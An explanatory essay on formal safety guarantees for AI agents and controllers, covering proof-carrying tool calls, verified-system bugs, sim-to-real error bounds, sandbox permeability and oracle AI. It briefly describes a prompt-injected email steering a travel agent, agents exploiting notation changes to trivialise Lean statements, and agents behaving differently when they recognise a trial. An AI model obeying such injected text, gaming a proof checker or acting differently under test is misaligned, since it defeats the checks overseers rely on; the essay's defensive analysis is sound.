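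The main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may spend up to 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. In an illustrative session, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but the statement it would have to prove is false, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

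PC2 gives the agent more freedom than a fixed set of permissions does. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros protects the budget, but it also forbids spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the other two, a total of only 1,900. Under PC2, the agent can book the expensive night if it proves that the total stays within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, given the same models and the same view, no safe rule can permit a call that fails their condition.

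### The seven assumptions

The guarantee depends on seven assumptions, which split up the premises of the simpler argument.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | Every statement whose proof the checker accepts is true | A bug lets a false statement through |
| A2, coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that can arise while the tool runs | A price changes faster than the model allows |
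| A3, initialization and control | The contract starts only in an acceptable state, and the control step passes only through acceptable states | The control step stops the cloud jobs too late |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Somebody replaces the input after the check |
| A5, fidelity | The state keeps describing the world truthfully | A hotel cancels a room that the record lists as held |
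| A6, adequacy | A world that an acceptable state describes is safe | The clauses require a flight and a hotel, but not on matching dates |
| A7, isolation | The agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent can delete emails directly |

Coverage and fidelity together serve the same purpose as the fidelity premise for the tank. Coverage concerns how the contract's state can change, and fidelity concerns whether that state still describes the world. The proof needs no assumption about the starting situation, because the control step activates the contract only when it finds acceptable conditions.

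By the world-safety theorem, if A1 to A6 hold, then $\mathit{Safe}(w)$ holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof is the same induction as for the tank, with tool calls and control steps in place of the tank's steps. The proof also covers the time during a call, which matters for payments because a merchant may charge the account before any confirmation arrives.

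Whether fidelity holds depends on what the records mean. If a hotel confirms a booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, the record "the hotel confirmed this booking on Monday" is still true, but "the hotel is holding a room" is not. A weaker record, like the first, makes fidelity easier to establish but adequacy harder, because a family needs a room and a past confirmation doesn't guarantee one.

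Isolation doesn't appear in the theorem, but without it coverage and fidelity would have to allow for everything the agent might do outside the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by considering a run of the same tool on the same input with all the agent's processes switched off. By their isolation lemma, under A7, anything that can happen to the world and the contract's state with the agent present can also happen in such a run. The agent can't touch the world, the state or the running tool, and the tool gets only a fixed input from the agent, so removing the agent's computation leaves the possible outcomes unchanged. Engineers can therefore check coverage and fidelity once, without any agent, and the result holds for every agent.

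Without isolation, an agent with direct access to the tank's drain valve could empty the tank while the control step is running. If the recorded level stays at 5, the record is false and fidelity fails. If the record changes to 0 but the control step's model doesn't include this change, coverage fails. Adding the change to the model doesn't help, because the control step could then lead to an empty tank, which violates A3. The engineers also can't solve the problem by declaring that a recorded level of 5 also describes an empty tank, because adequacy would then fail.

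An agent doesn't need to be isolated from something if the models cover every possible use of it and all of those uses are safe. Usually, though, the agent runs in a container whose only network route, if the contract allows one, is to the company that runs the language model. That company sees whatever the agent sends it, so a contract about private data has to treat the company as a recipient.

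### The payment ledger

An appendix works through the assumptions for an agent that pays merchants within a budget $B$. To make a payment, the Airlock's payment tool records a spending limit in the Airlock's ledger before asking the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card.

For payment $j$, let $r_j$ be the limit in the ledger, $u_j$ the limit the provider has issued, and $a_j$ the amount that merchants have charged. The ledger describes the world truthfully if, for every payment,

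$$a_j \le u_j \le r_j.$$

The clause is that the limits in the ledger add up to no more than $B$. Adding up the inequalities gives

$$\sum_j a_j \;\le\; \sum_j r_j \;\le\; B,$$

so the actual charges stay within the budget. This establishes adequacy with nothing more than arithmetic.

With a budget of 2,000 euros and ledger entries of 900 and 500, the agent can prove that a payment of up to 600 is acceptable. If the first merchant charges only 850, the ledger entry stays at 900, so the agent can't make a 650 payment even though it would fit the budget. This caution is necessary because charges can arrive late. If the ledger recorded only receipts, an agent could issue three instructions for 900 euros each before the first receipt arrived, and merchants could then charge 2,700.

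The ledger stays correct under two conditions. First, only the Airlock may issue instructions, always after recording them, and nobody may remove or lower an entry. Second, the provider must keep all charges, including fees, within each limit and reject charges that have no instruction. Engineers can verify the Airlock's part, but the people who sign the contract don't build the provider's system and have to rely on evidence about it. If the provider allows charges to exceed a limit by 20 euros, the ledger has to record 20 euros more. The protection continues after the contract closes, as long as nobody can issue new instructions and the provider keeps to its limits.

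Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging such arguments as reusable modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Each module's guarantee depends on how the other modules behave, as in an assume-guarantee contract.

They have also written PC2 in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program can check every step of a mathematical proof. Their public repository contains the definitions and the checked proofs, but the paper doesn't list which of its theorems these cover. Machine checking guards against mistakes in the mathematics, but it can't show that a payment provider respects its limits.

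According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. These changes can turn a difficult statement into a trivial one, so the Airlock writes the statement itself.

The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often agents would find the proofs they need in time. An agent that never finds one does no harm, but it also gets no work done. The approach works best for budgets and lists of recipients, because the Airlock can keep the relevant records itself. For questions of judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the contract names an "expert", which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and treats its answer as correct. The agent can't book a hotel with a low rating, but a hotel can write its description to get a high rating from the expert. This is a problem of adequacy, which no proof about tool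 calls can solve.

### Where verified systems have failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent, which is notoriously hard to program correctly.

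| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. Of the 555 known bugs they sampled from four unverified systems, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The two counts come from different methods, so they don't show how much verification reduces bugs overall, but they do suggest that the proofs worked where they applied.

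The 11 bugs in the connecting code are failures of fidelity, because that code, or something it relied on, didn't behave as the verified code expected. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi cleared its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Verdi's proof didn't consider memory, and the code that a tool generated from the verified program ran out of memory and crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

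Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar covered only safety properties (that certain bad things never happen), so a server that stopped didn't necessarily violate them.

The specification bugs concern adequacy. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it stopped filtering out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. Carrying out a request twice could be serious in an application such as bank transfers. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to rule this out, so they didn't consider it a bug. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition it had already established, so the check could never fail.

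The bugs in the verification tools undermine the premise that a reported proof exists. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, one of IronFleet's tools reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program containing a false claim. Incompatible libraries in IronFleet's package caused the crash.

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, which translate C programs into machine code, using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Fonseca and colleagues don't say in their summary where in CompCert the bugs were, so we can't tell from the count alone which premise failed. They do report that Yang and colleagues also concluded that verification reduces bugs but doesn't replace testing. Antithesis, which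 sells software testing, likewise argues that programs based on Raft, the protocol in Verdi, are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions.

Fidelity is the weakest premise in Fonseca and colleagues' count, accounting for 11 of 16 bugs. The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. Testing also finds a crashed server more easily than a missing requirement, so the count may understate failures of adequacy. For an AI agent, adequacy could be the weaker of the two, because the agent may be asked to do things like plan a good family holiday. Nobody has defined that the way computer scientists, after decades of debate, have fairly precisely defined consistent data.

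An agent is also more likely than an ordinary user to find the errors that remain. One of Verdi's bugs let a client make the server run several commands instead of one by putting a line break inside a request. If a booking tool had the same bug, an agent could put a line break in a hotel's name and make two bookings with a valid proof for only one, because the proof would rely on an incorrect model of the tool.

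Despite their consequences, such errors are relatively easy to look for, because the specification, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts. The tests duplicate network messages, interrupt disk writes and break the verified program to see whether the proof still passes. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed them after finding the bugs.

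## Guarantees with a margin for model error

The argument from the model to the world fails if the real system takes even one step that the model doesn't allow. If the real pump adds 1.99 units instead of 2, the fidelity premise is false and the guarantee no longer follows. But engineers often get useful results from imperfect models, so a guarantee should be able to hold despite some error. How much error it can allow depends on whether the model is badly wrong on a few steps or slightly wrong on all of them.

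### Rare errors

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ on the chance that a proof holds up in reality, where $n$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step. The bound falls quickly as $n$ grows.

| Chance of an error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
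| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The first step goes as the model predicts with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. If it does, the second step also goes as predicted with at least that probability, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound. The errors don't have to be independent, but $\epsilon$ has to hold at every step, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. An average rate isn't enough. Suppose a pipe is certain to burst on one of the next 1,000 days, and every day is equally likely. The chance of a burst on any particular day is 0.001, so the bound would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, but the actual chance of getting through all 1,000 days is zero.

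Long runs require very small error rates. If the tank takes one step per hour and the waterworks wants a 99% guarantee for a year, the model can be wrong on only about one step in 870,000. Redundancy can help, because two independent components that each fail once in 1,000 steps fail together only once in a million steps. But the two smart-home simulators made the same mistakes, so their errors were far from independent.

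The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every error as a disaster. Suppose the model's only error is that users draw 3 units on one step in 1,000. The original controller pumps at level 4 or lower, which makes up for any ordinary draw, so the tank empties only after at least three of these large draws (with levels of 5, 2, 1 and 0, for example). The chance of three or more in 1,000 steps is about 8%. The users therefore have water throughout with a probability of at least about 92%, although the general bound gives only 37%. Engineers can often improve a guarantee by proving that the system survives one or two errors.

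The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, gives a related guarantee for probabilistic models. The *total variation* distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the model's distribution over next states is within $\epsilon$ of the real one in total variation for every state and action, then the probability of any event over $n$ steps differs by at most $n\epsilon$ between the model and reality.

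This is because we can turn an $n$-step run in the model into a real run by replacing its steps with real ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $\epsilon$, so all $n$ replacements change it by at most $n\epsilon$. For example, if the model gives a 2% chance of a flood within 100 steps and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the real chance is at most 3%.

A slightly more careful argument replaces $n\epsilon$ with $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is never larger. A policy that is certain to succeed in the model then succeeds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, the same bound as before.

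However, neither result helps with a pump that always adds 2.01 units instead of 2. The predicted level is then wrong on every step with the pump on, so $\epsilon$ is 1, even though the error is only 0.01 units.

### Small errors on every step

Engineers need a limit on the size of errors like this. Suppose the tank can hold any amount of water, users draw any amount up to 2 units per step, and the pump adds between 1.9 and 2.1. If the users keep drawing 2 and the pump keeps adding 1.9, the level falls by 0.1 per step and the tank goes from 3 units to empty in 30 steps. The earlier proof had no margin because it depended on the pump replacing the largest possible draw exactly. No other controller would help, since the tank would lose water even if the pump never stopped.

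A slightly larger pump, which adds between 2 and 2.2 units, solves the problem. Under the original rule, the level then stays above 2 and never exceeds 6.2. This guarantee holds for any number of steps, whereas a guarantee that allows for rare errors of any size gets weaker with every step.

A *simulation-gap function* gives such a limit for every situation. Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state that a simple model predicts from state $x$ and input $u$, and $\hat f(x,u)$ the next state in a more detailed system. The function $\gamma$ has to satisfy

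$$|\hat f_i(x,u)-f_i(x,u)|\le\gamma_i(x,u)$$

for each part $i$ of the state, such as each of a robot's coordinates. Engineers then design a controller that works for every next state within $\gamma$ of the prediction. If $\gamma$ is correct, the simple model with this margin is an over-approximation of the detailed system.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, estimate $\gamma$ from paired data.

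1. Choose a grid of states and inputs so fine that every possible case lies close to a grid point.
2. At each grid point, run both systems for one step and record the difference.
3. Train a neural network whose output is at least as large as every recorded difference, while keeping its highest output as low as possible.
4. Add an allowance for the cases between grid points.

The allowance depends on the dynamics being smooth. If the error in the predicted level changes by at most 0.5 units for each unit change in the tank's water level, and the nearest tested level is 0.1 units away, the error can be at most 0.05 units larger than the error at that tested level. The full allowance also covers changes in the network's own output. Sangeerth and Jagtap use a finite number of samples to estimate how fast the error can change, so a sudden jump between two grid points could make the guarantee false.

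They tested the method on a wheeled robot and a pendulum, using a physics simulator as the detailed system in both tests. When the controller's design didn't account for the gap, the simulated robot hit an obstacle and the pendulum left its permitted range. Controllers designed to account for the gap avoided both failures.

This method assumes that the simulator always gives the same result for the same input. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) drop that assumption in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They took a controller designed with an earlier gap function and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random noise. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

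Their new function limits the gap between the model's prediction and the *average* next state in the simulator. They estimate this average by repeating each tested step 1,000 times. If the variance of the results is at most $M$, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that the average of $N$ repetitions is off by more than $\delta$ is at most $M/(\delta^2N)$. Adding up these probabilities for the robot's two coordinates and its heading gives a guarantee of 95.95%. The guarantee for a pendulum is 93.8%. With the new controller, the robot completed all 1,000 runs without a collision.

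The runs are more convincing than the guarantee. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the average, which can be safe when individual runs aren't. For example, if the tank ends up empty half the time and overflowing the other half, its average level is 5. The 95.95% also applies to each state and input separately, whereas a run depends on the bound being right in many states. With the variance limits printed in the paper, its formula gives about 57% instead, so at least one of the printed figures seems to be wrong.

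The paper's bound allows for an error of about 0.11 in the robot's position at every step, but the robot can move only 0.01 in a step, which lasts a hundredth of a second. If errors that large could occur in any direction, no steering could keep the robot away from the obstacles. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the controller worked.

Both papers also compare a simple model with a simulator and leave real-world data to future work. Anyone who wants to release a controller needs a bound on the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

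### Measuring the gap on real robots

In an earlier paper, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure that gap directly. They run random trials on the real robot, compare each result with the model's prediction, and record the largest gap. After $N$ trials, they have confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$ that the probability of a larger gap in another trial of the same kind is at most $\epsilon$.

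This bound needs no assumption about smoothness or the shape of the distribution. A random trial has a 99% chance of missing the largest 1% of all possible gaps, so the chance that 299 independent trials all miss them is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. If any trial hits one, at most 1% of future gaps can exceed the largest one recorded. So 299 trials are enough for a 99% bound with 95% confidence. A 99.9% bound at the same confidence needs 2,995.

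The same reasoning applies to whole runs. If 299 random runs all succeed, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Akella and colleagues tested their method on small wheeled robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium laboratory and on a four-legged robot. They modelled each robot as a point that drives forwards or backwards and turns. In each trial, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and measured where it went. The largest gap between the model's prediction and the robot's movement in 600 Robotarium trials was 0.198. This means, with 95% confidence, that the gap would be no larger than 0.198 in at least 99.5% of such trials. They ran 100 trials on the four-legged robot, enough to bound the gap in 97% of trials.

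They then added a random error, no larger than the measured gap, to every simulated step, and looked for controllers that could still reach a goal without hitting anything. They accepted a controller once tests in random simulated scenarios showed with 95% confidence that it was safe at least 99% of the time. They ran the accepted controllers directly on the real robots, and these succeeded in all 40 further runs on the Robotarium and all 10 with the four-legged robot.

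These successes are encouraging, but on their own they are consistent with failure rates of up to about 7% and 26%. The 99% from simulation doesn't automatically apply outside the simulation.

The measured bound covers only one step. A run can last up to 200 steps, and if each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that none of them does may be as low as 37%. Testing single steps also saves less work than it seems to. To guarantee a 1,000-step run with 99% probability, engineers would need about 300,000 single-step trials, roughly the number of steps in 299 complete runs. But they can reuse the single-step measurements to check other controllers.

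The simulated errors are also random, so they tend to cancel out, while real errors may all go in the same direction. A pump that is always 0.1 units short per step falls 3 units behind in 30 steps, which can empty the tank. If the error is instead random at each step, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the total after 30 steps is typically only about 0.3 units.

Akella and colleagues also tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before finding ones that passed. The 95% confidence applies to a controller chosen in advance. If ten controllers are all slightly too unsafe, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40%. They checked the final controllers again in 20,000 simulated scenarios, and the result held.

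In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, the same three researchers, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), showed how much the gap depends on the surroundings. They scored how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed, with a negative score meaning that it broke the specification. They used an optimisation method instead of random trials to search for the commands that gave the lowest simulated score and the largest difference between simulated and real scores. The largest difference was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp with a slope of about 4 degrees. The values for grass and sand fell between these.

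The lowest simulated score was 0.014, so the robot seemed to pass. Subtracting the gap measured in the laboratory gives −0.091, so failure was possible, and the real robot did fail there, with a score of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think its battery was losing charge, which weakened the motors. On the other surfaces it failed by slipping. The measured gap correctly showed that the simulated pass was unreliable, but a margin based on the laboratory gap would have been too small for the ramp.

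### Policies for a whole family of simulators

Another approach is to train a policy for many possible worlds, assuming that the real one is among them. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee of this kind for linear systems with Gaussian noise in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*. In these systems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus random noise, and the agent sees only noisy measurements of the state.

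Let $\mathscr{E}$ be the family of simulators, $V^\pi(\Theta)$ the total cost of policy $\pi$ in system $\Theta$, and $V^*(\Theta)$ the lowest cost that any policy could achieve there. Training chooses the policy

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RT}}=\arg\min_\pi\max_{\Theta\in\mathscr{E}}\left[V^\pi(\Theta)-V^*(\Theta)\right],$$

which is the one that loses the least in the system that suits it worst. Over a task of $H$ steps in the real system, its extra cost grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta H}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ measures how complex the family is. The extra cost per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer.

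This is possible because the policy can use all its past observations. For example, if one simulated pump adds 1.5 units and another adds 2.5, a policy can watch the level for a few steps, work out which pump it has, and adjust, though it makes some mistakes in the meantime. Hu and colleagues also prove that for some families no policy can avoid a performance loss that grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$, so better training wouldn't remove it.

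Unlike the older result on domain randomisation, the theorem doesn't need training to include simulators very close to the real system. Both results limit only the total cost, so neither rules out a flood. The theorem requires the real system to be stable and to belong exactly to the family of simulators. If the real tank leaks and no simulator in the family includes leaks, the theorem doesn't apply, however many pumps the family covers. Adding leaks, rain and faulty sensors to the family makes this assumption more plausible, but can increase $\delta$ and weaken the guarantee.

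### Which assumptions hold for software and people

The sampling bounds require trials that resemble real use. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If each mile counts as an independent trial, confidence in this conclusion is only about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles. Even then, the result might stop holding if people get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

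Robots avoid much of this problem when engineers can test them where people will use them, because slopes and friction don't change in response to the test results. Users do react, and attackers look for weaknesses, so a 1% failure rate in random trials is a poor guide to how often a system will fail when somebody is searching for that 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the use of powerful AI to create new situations, so engineers should assume that conditions will change.

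Much of a robot's motion is plausibly smooth, though contact with the ground or a wall can cause sudden changes. Sudden changes are common throughout software. For example, adding one space to a file path can turn a command that deletes one folder into a command that deletes two. No command lies halfway between them, so engineers can't test a grid of commands and assume that everything in between behaves similarly.

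For the same reason, the size of an error in a software model is difficult to measure. If a model puts a robot 2 centimetres from its true position, engineers can keep the robot 2 centimetres further from the wall. No such margin can correct a model that predicts an email will go to one customer when it goes to another. A robot's inertia also limits how far it can move in a hundredth of a second, whereas an agent with access to a bank account may be able to empty the account in a single action. Researchers have mostly measured the gaps for household and software agents as failure rates, which vary widely with the task.

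It is also easier to defend the assumption that the real system belongs to a known family when the system is a robot. Its designers know the equations of motion and may be unsure only about a few numbers, such as mass and friction. Nobody has such equations for how a company's customers will respond to an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining a strong model of the engineered parts with a weaker model of the people. This makes sense for the waterworks, where the model can include a measured margin of error for the pump and allow users to draw any amount of water within a stated limit.

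Finally, the error rate must not rise when an agent optimises against the model, as it tends to when the search favours actions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is wrong for one in 1,000 combinations of state and action. Random trials will show an error rate of about 0.001, but a policy that benefits from one of these mistakes may repeat it at every step. The rate measured under random commands doesn't hold for such a policy, though a gap function that covers every state and input still does.

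Engineers can deal with this by training the policy first and then running fresh trials with it. If they test several policies and release one that passes, they need more trials for each. To be 95% confident that no policy with a failure rate above 1% passes, they need 299 successful trials when testing one policy and 757 per policy when testing 100. For a million policies, they need only 1,673 each. But the trials must run on the real system, under the conditions in which people will use it. The agent also must not behave differently because it recognises a trial, which a language model is more likely to do than a pump controller.

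A software agent can still have a margin when the harm is a quantity with a known limit. One example is the extra 20 euros in the payment ledger. This margin requires only that the provider never exceed a spending limit by more than 20 euros, so it doesn't depend on random trials or smooth dynamics.

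## What leaves the sandbox, and what it can affect

A payment changes a bank balance as soon as it goes through, so an engineer has to model the bank to judge the payment. A mathematical proof changes nothing until somebody reads or uses it, and a computer can judge it just by checking each step.

### Six kinds of output

The table sorts outputs roughly by how much of the world somebody has to model before judging them.

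| Output | What the model must include | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Nothing beyond the rules of logic | A proof that the modelled level stays between 3 and 6 |
| Program for specified machines | The programming language, the machine and the permitted inputs | Software that adds up water bills |
| Fixed plan | The starting state and everything that can happen before the last step | "Add 1 unit per step for four steps" |
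| Policy that reacts to observations | Everything that can happen while the policy runs, and the sensors | "Pump when the level is 4 or lower" |
| Physical design | Materials, manufacture, wear and the places where people will install it | Drawings for a new pump |
| Advice that people act on | What people will understand, believe and do | "Ask residents to save water" |

The order has exceptions. A fixed plan to release a chemical into a river needs a much bigger model than a thermostat's policy does.

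Checking a program requires little modelling of the world if somebody has already specified the machine it runs on. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI translates C code into Rust. The world model contains only the inputs that the program may receive and, for security, what an attacker can do. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their hardware. In one type of attack, a program accesses the same row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

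### Properties of an output and properties of its outcomes

An *output property* can be checked from the output alone, such as "this schedule has four steps". An *outcome property* concerns what happens when somebody uses the output, such as "the tank doesn't run dry". The schedule in the table is safe if the tank starts at level 5, but if the tank starts at level 1, the same schedule can empty it in one step.

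Let $P(o)$ mean that output $o$ has some output property, $W$ be the set of situations in which people may use it, and $R(o,w)$ the set of outcomes that may follow in situation $w$. Checking $P$ is enough for safety only if somebody has shown that

$$P(o)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathit{Safe}(w')\quad\text{for every } w\in W \text{ and every } w'\in R(o,w).$$

This requires a model of $R$ and, as in an assume-guarantee contract, a statement of what belongs in $W$. But engineers have to do this only once, and can then check $P$ for each new output. The guard on the tank works this way, since it only compares each command with its list.

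For a formal proof, it may be enough to check the output property, that the theorem follows from the axioms. The same is true of a program that only has to sort a list correctly, but almost never of advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. This requires a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

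Physical designs can have useful output and outcome properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the engineers list the forbidden sequences, the machine can check an output property by comparing each order with the list. Whether a new, unlisted sequence would make people ill is an outcome property, and judging it takes a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

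People can also use a correct output to do harm. A correct proof might show how to break a widely used cipher, and a program that correctly erases disks works just as well on a stolen disk. The original guarantees still hold, because the theorem follows from the axioms and the disk is blank, but they don't guarantee that the proof or program will leave people no worse off. That would be an outcome property, and proving it would require modeling the people who might use the output.

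### A schedule and a rule for the same tank

Suppose the pump has an extra setting that adds 1 unit per step. The tank starts at level 5, and a fixed schedule uses this setting at every step, whatever the level. The users still draw 0, 1 or 2 units, so each step changes the level by at most 1. After $n$ steps,

$$5-n \;\le\; s_n \;\le\; 5+n.$$

After four steps the level is between 1 and 9, so the schedule is provably safe for four steps. It isn't safe for five, because if users draw 2 units every time, the level falls by 1 each step, from 5 to 0.

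No other fixed schedule can guarantee five safe steps either. The pump does the same thing in a run where nobody draws water as in one where users draw 2 units at every step, so the levels in the two runs move apart by 2 units per step and would be 10 units apart after five. Safe levels range from 1 to 9, so they are at most 8 units apart, and in at least one run the tank must have run dry or overflowed.

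If the three draws are equally likely, the schedule has less than a 1% chance of failing at the fifth step. But the tank lasts only 37.5 steps on average.

With the same tank and users, the original rule keeps the level between 3 and 6 for any number of steps. When users draw a lot, the level falls, which makes the controller switch the pump on. In general, without feedback, uncertainty about what has happened builds up with every step. A policy with feedback can correct for each disturbance before the next ones add to it.

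The controller doesn't need a reading at every step. If it reads the level $L$ once every four steps and pumps a total of $9-L$ units over those steps, as early as possible, the level always stays between 1 and 9.

If a controller uses feedback, the sandbox must also model the sensors. The fixed schedule works just as well with a broken sensor. The original rule tolerates readings that are wrong by up to 2 units, but not by 3. The controller that reads every four steps tolerates no error. When the level is 5 but the sensor reads 4, it pumps 5 units, and the tank overflows if nobody draws water.

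Anyone who can falsify the readings can also influence the pump. For a language-model agent that reacts to emails and web pages, the readings include any text a stranger might send it. An operator may therefore prefer a fixed plan for a short task. A person can read a list of ten files an agent would delete, but can't read every decision a file-deleting policy might make.

### Does usefulness reopen the closed world?

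There is a general argument that no sandbox can be both closed and useful.

1. An output is useful only if it changes something outside the sandbox, even if this is only what somebody knows.
2. What follows from the change depends partly on things that the sandbox doesn't model.
3. The check covers only what the sandbox models.
4. The check therefore leaves some consequences of every useful output unchecked.

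An operator can avoid this conclusion by letting nothing out, but then there is no reason to run the agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, make a similar point about digital markets where AI agents trade with each other, which they call a "sandbox economy". They define its *permeability* as the extent to which events inside can influence the outside, and events outside can influence the inside. In their view, "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because the agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. (They use "sandbox" loosely. A fully permeable one that nobody planned is, in practice, just AI agents taking part in the existing economy.)

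Operators can also make a sandbox partly permeable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving the agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. If the agents can exchange at most 10,000 euros' worth per day, a crash in their market can't move more than that through the exchange in a day. A crash could still cause harm in other ways, for example if outside firms relied on the agents' prices.

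The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an unchecked consequence matters only if it affects the property somebody wants to guarantee. For example, nothing readers do with a theorem can change whether it follows from its axioms, but almost anything they do with it could affect whether somebody gets hurt. Operators can reduce the problem of unchecked consequences by restricting the form of the output, asking for outputs that others can check, or releasing outputs in stages.

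### AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, since people can act on its answers.

An oracle can cause harm even if all its answers are accurate. Suppose the waterworks asks the oracle whether the tank will run dry this week and publishes the answer. If the answer is "yes", worried residents draw 3 units per step to store water, which empties the tank. If the answer is "no", they draw the usual amounts and the tank does not run dry. Either answer comes true once the waterworks publishes it, so rewarding the oracle only for accuracy does not steer it toward "no".

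Dalrymple and colleagues mention a cautious specification that would require the AI to have no incentive to influence the outside world. If the AI is an oracle, which only answers questions, developers could move towards this by scoring it only on answers that nobody outside sees. Influencing people outside would then not improve its score, but the answers they do read would still affect them.

An oracle's answers are easier to check when there are fewer it can give. If it can only answer yes or no, an engineer can work out beforehand what would follow from each answer, which nobody can do for every possible page of text.

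A narrow format limits how much an answer can persuade people or reveal, but it doesn't make the answer less important. A wrong "yes" to "Is this water safe to drink?" could poison a town. Short answers also add up. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters.

### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one, so people don't have to understand the proof or the AI that produced it.

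This got a large test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming four things.

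1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

These criteria come from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which shows why the statement needs its own check. One natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean compiles without errors but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the claim it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results, 290 of them with Lean code by Xena's count. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

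The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. The essential definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines for the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI system has proved in Lean. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

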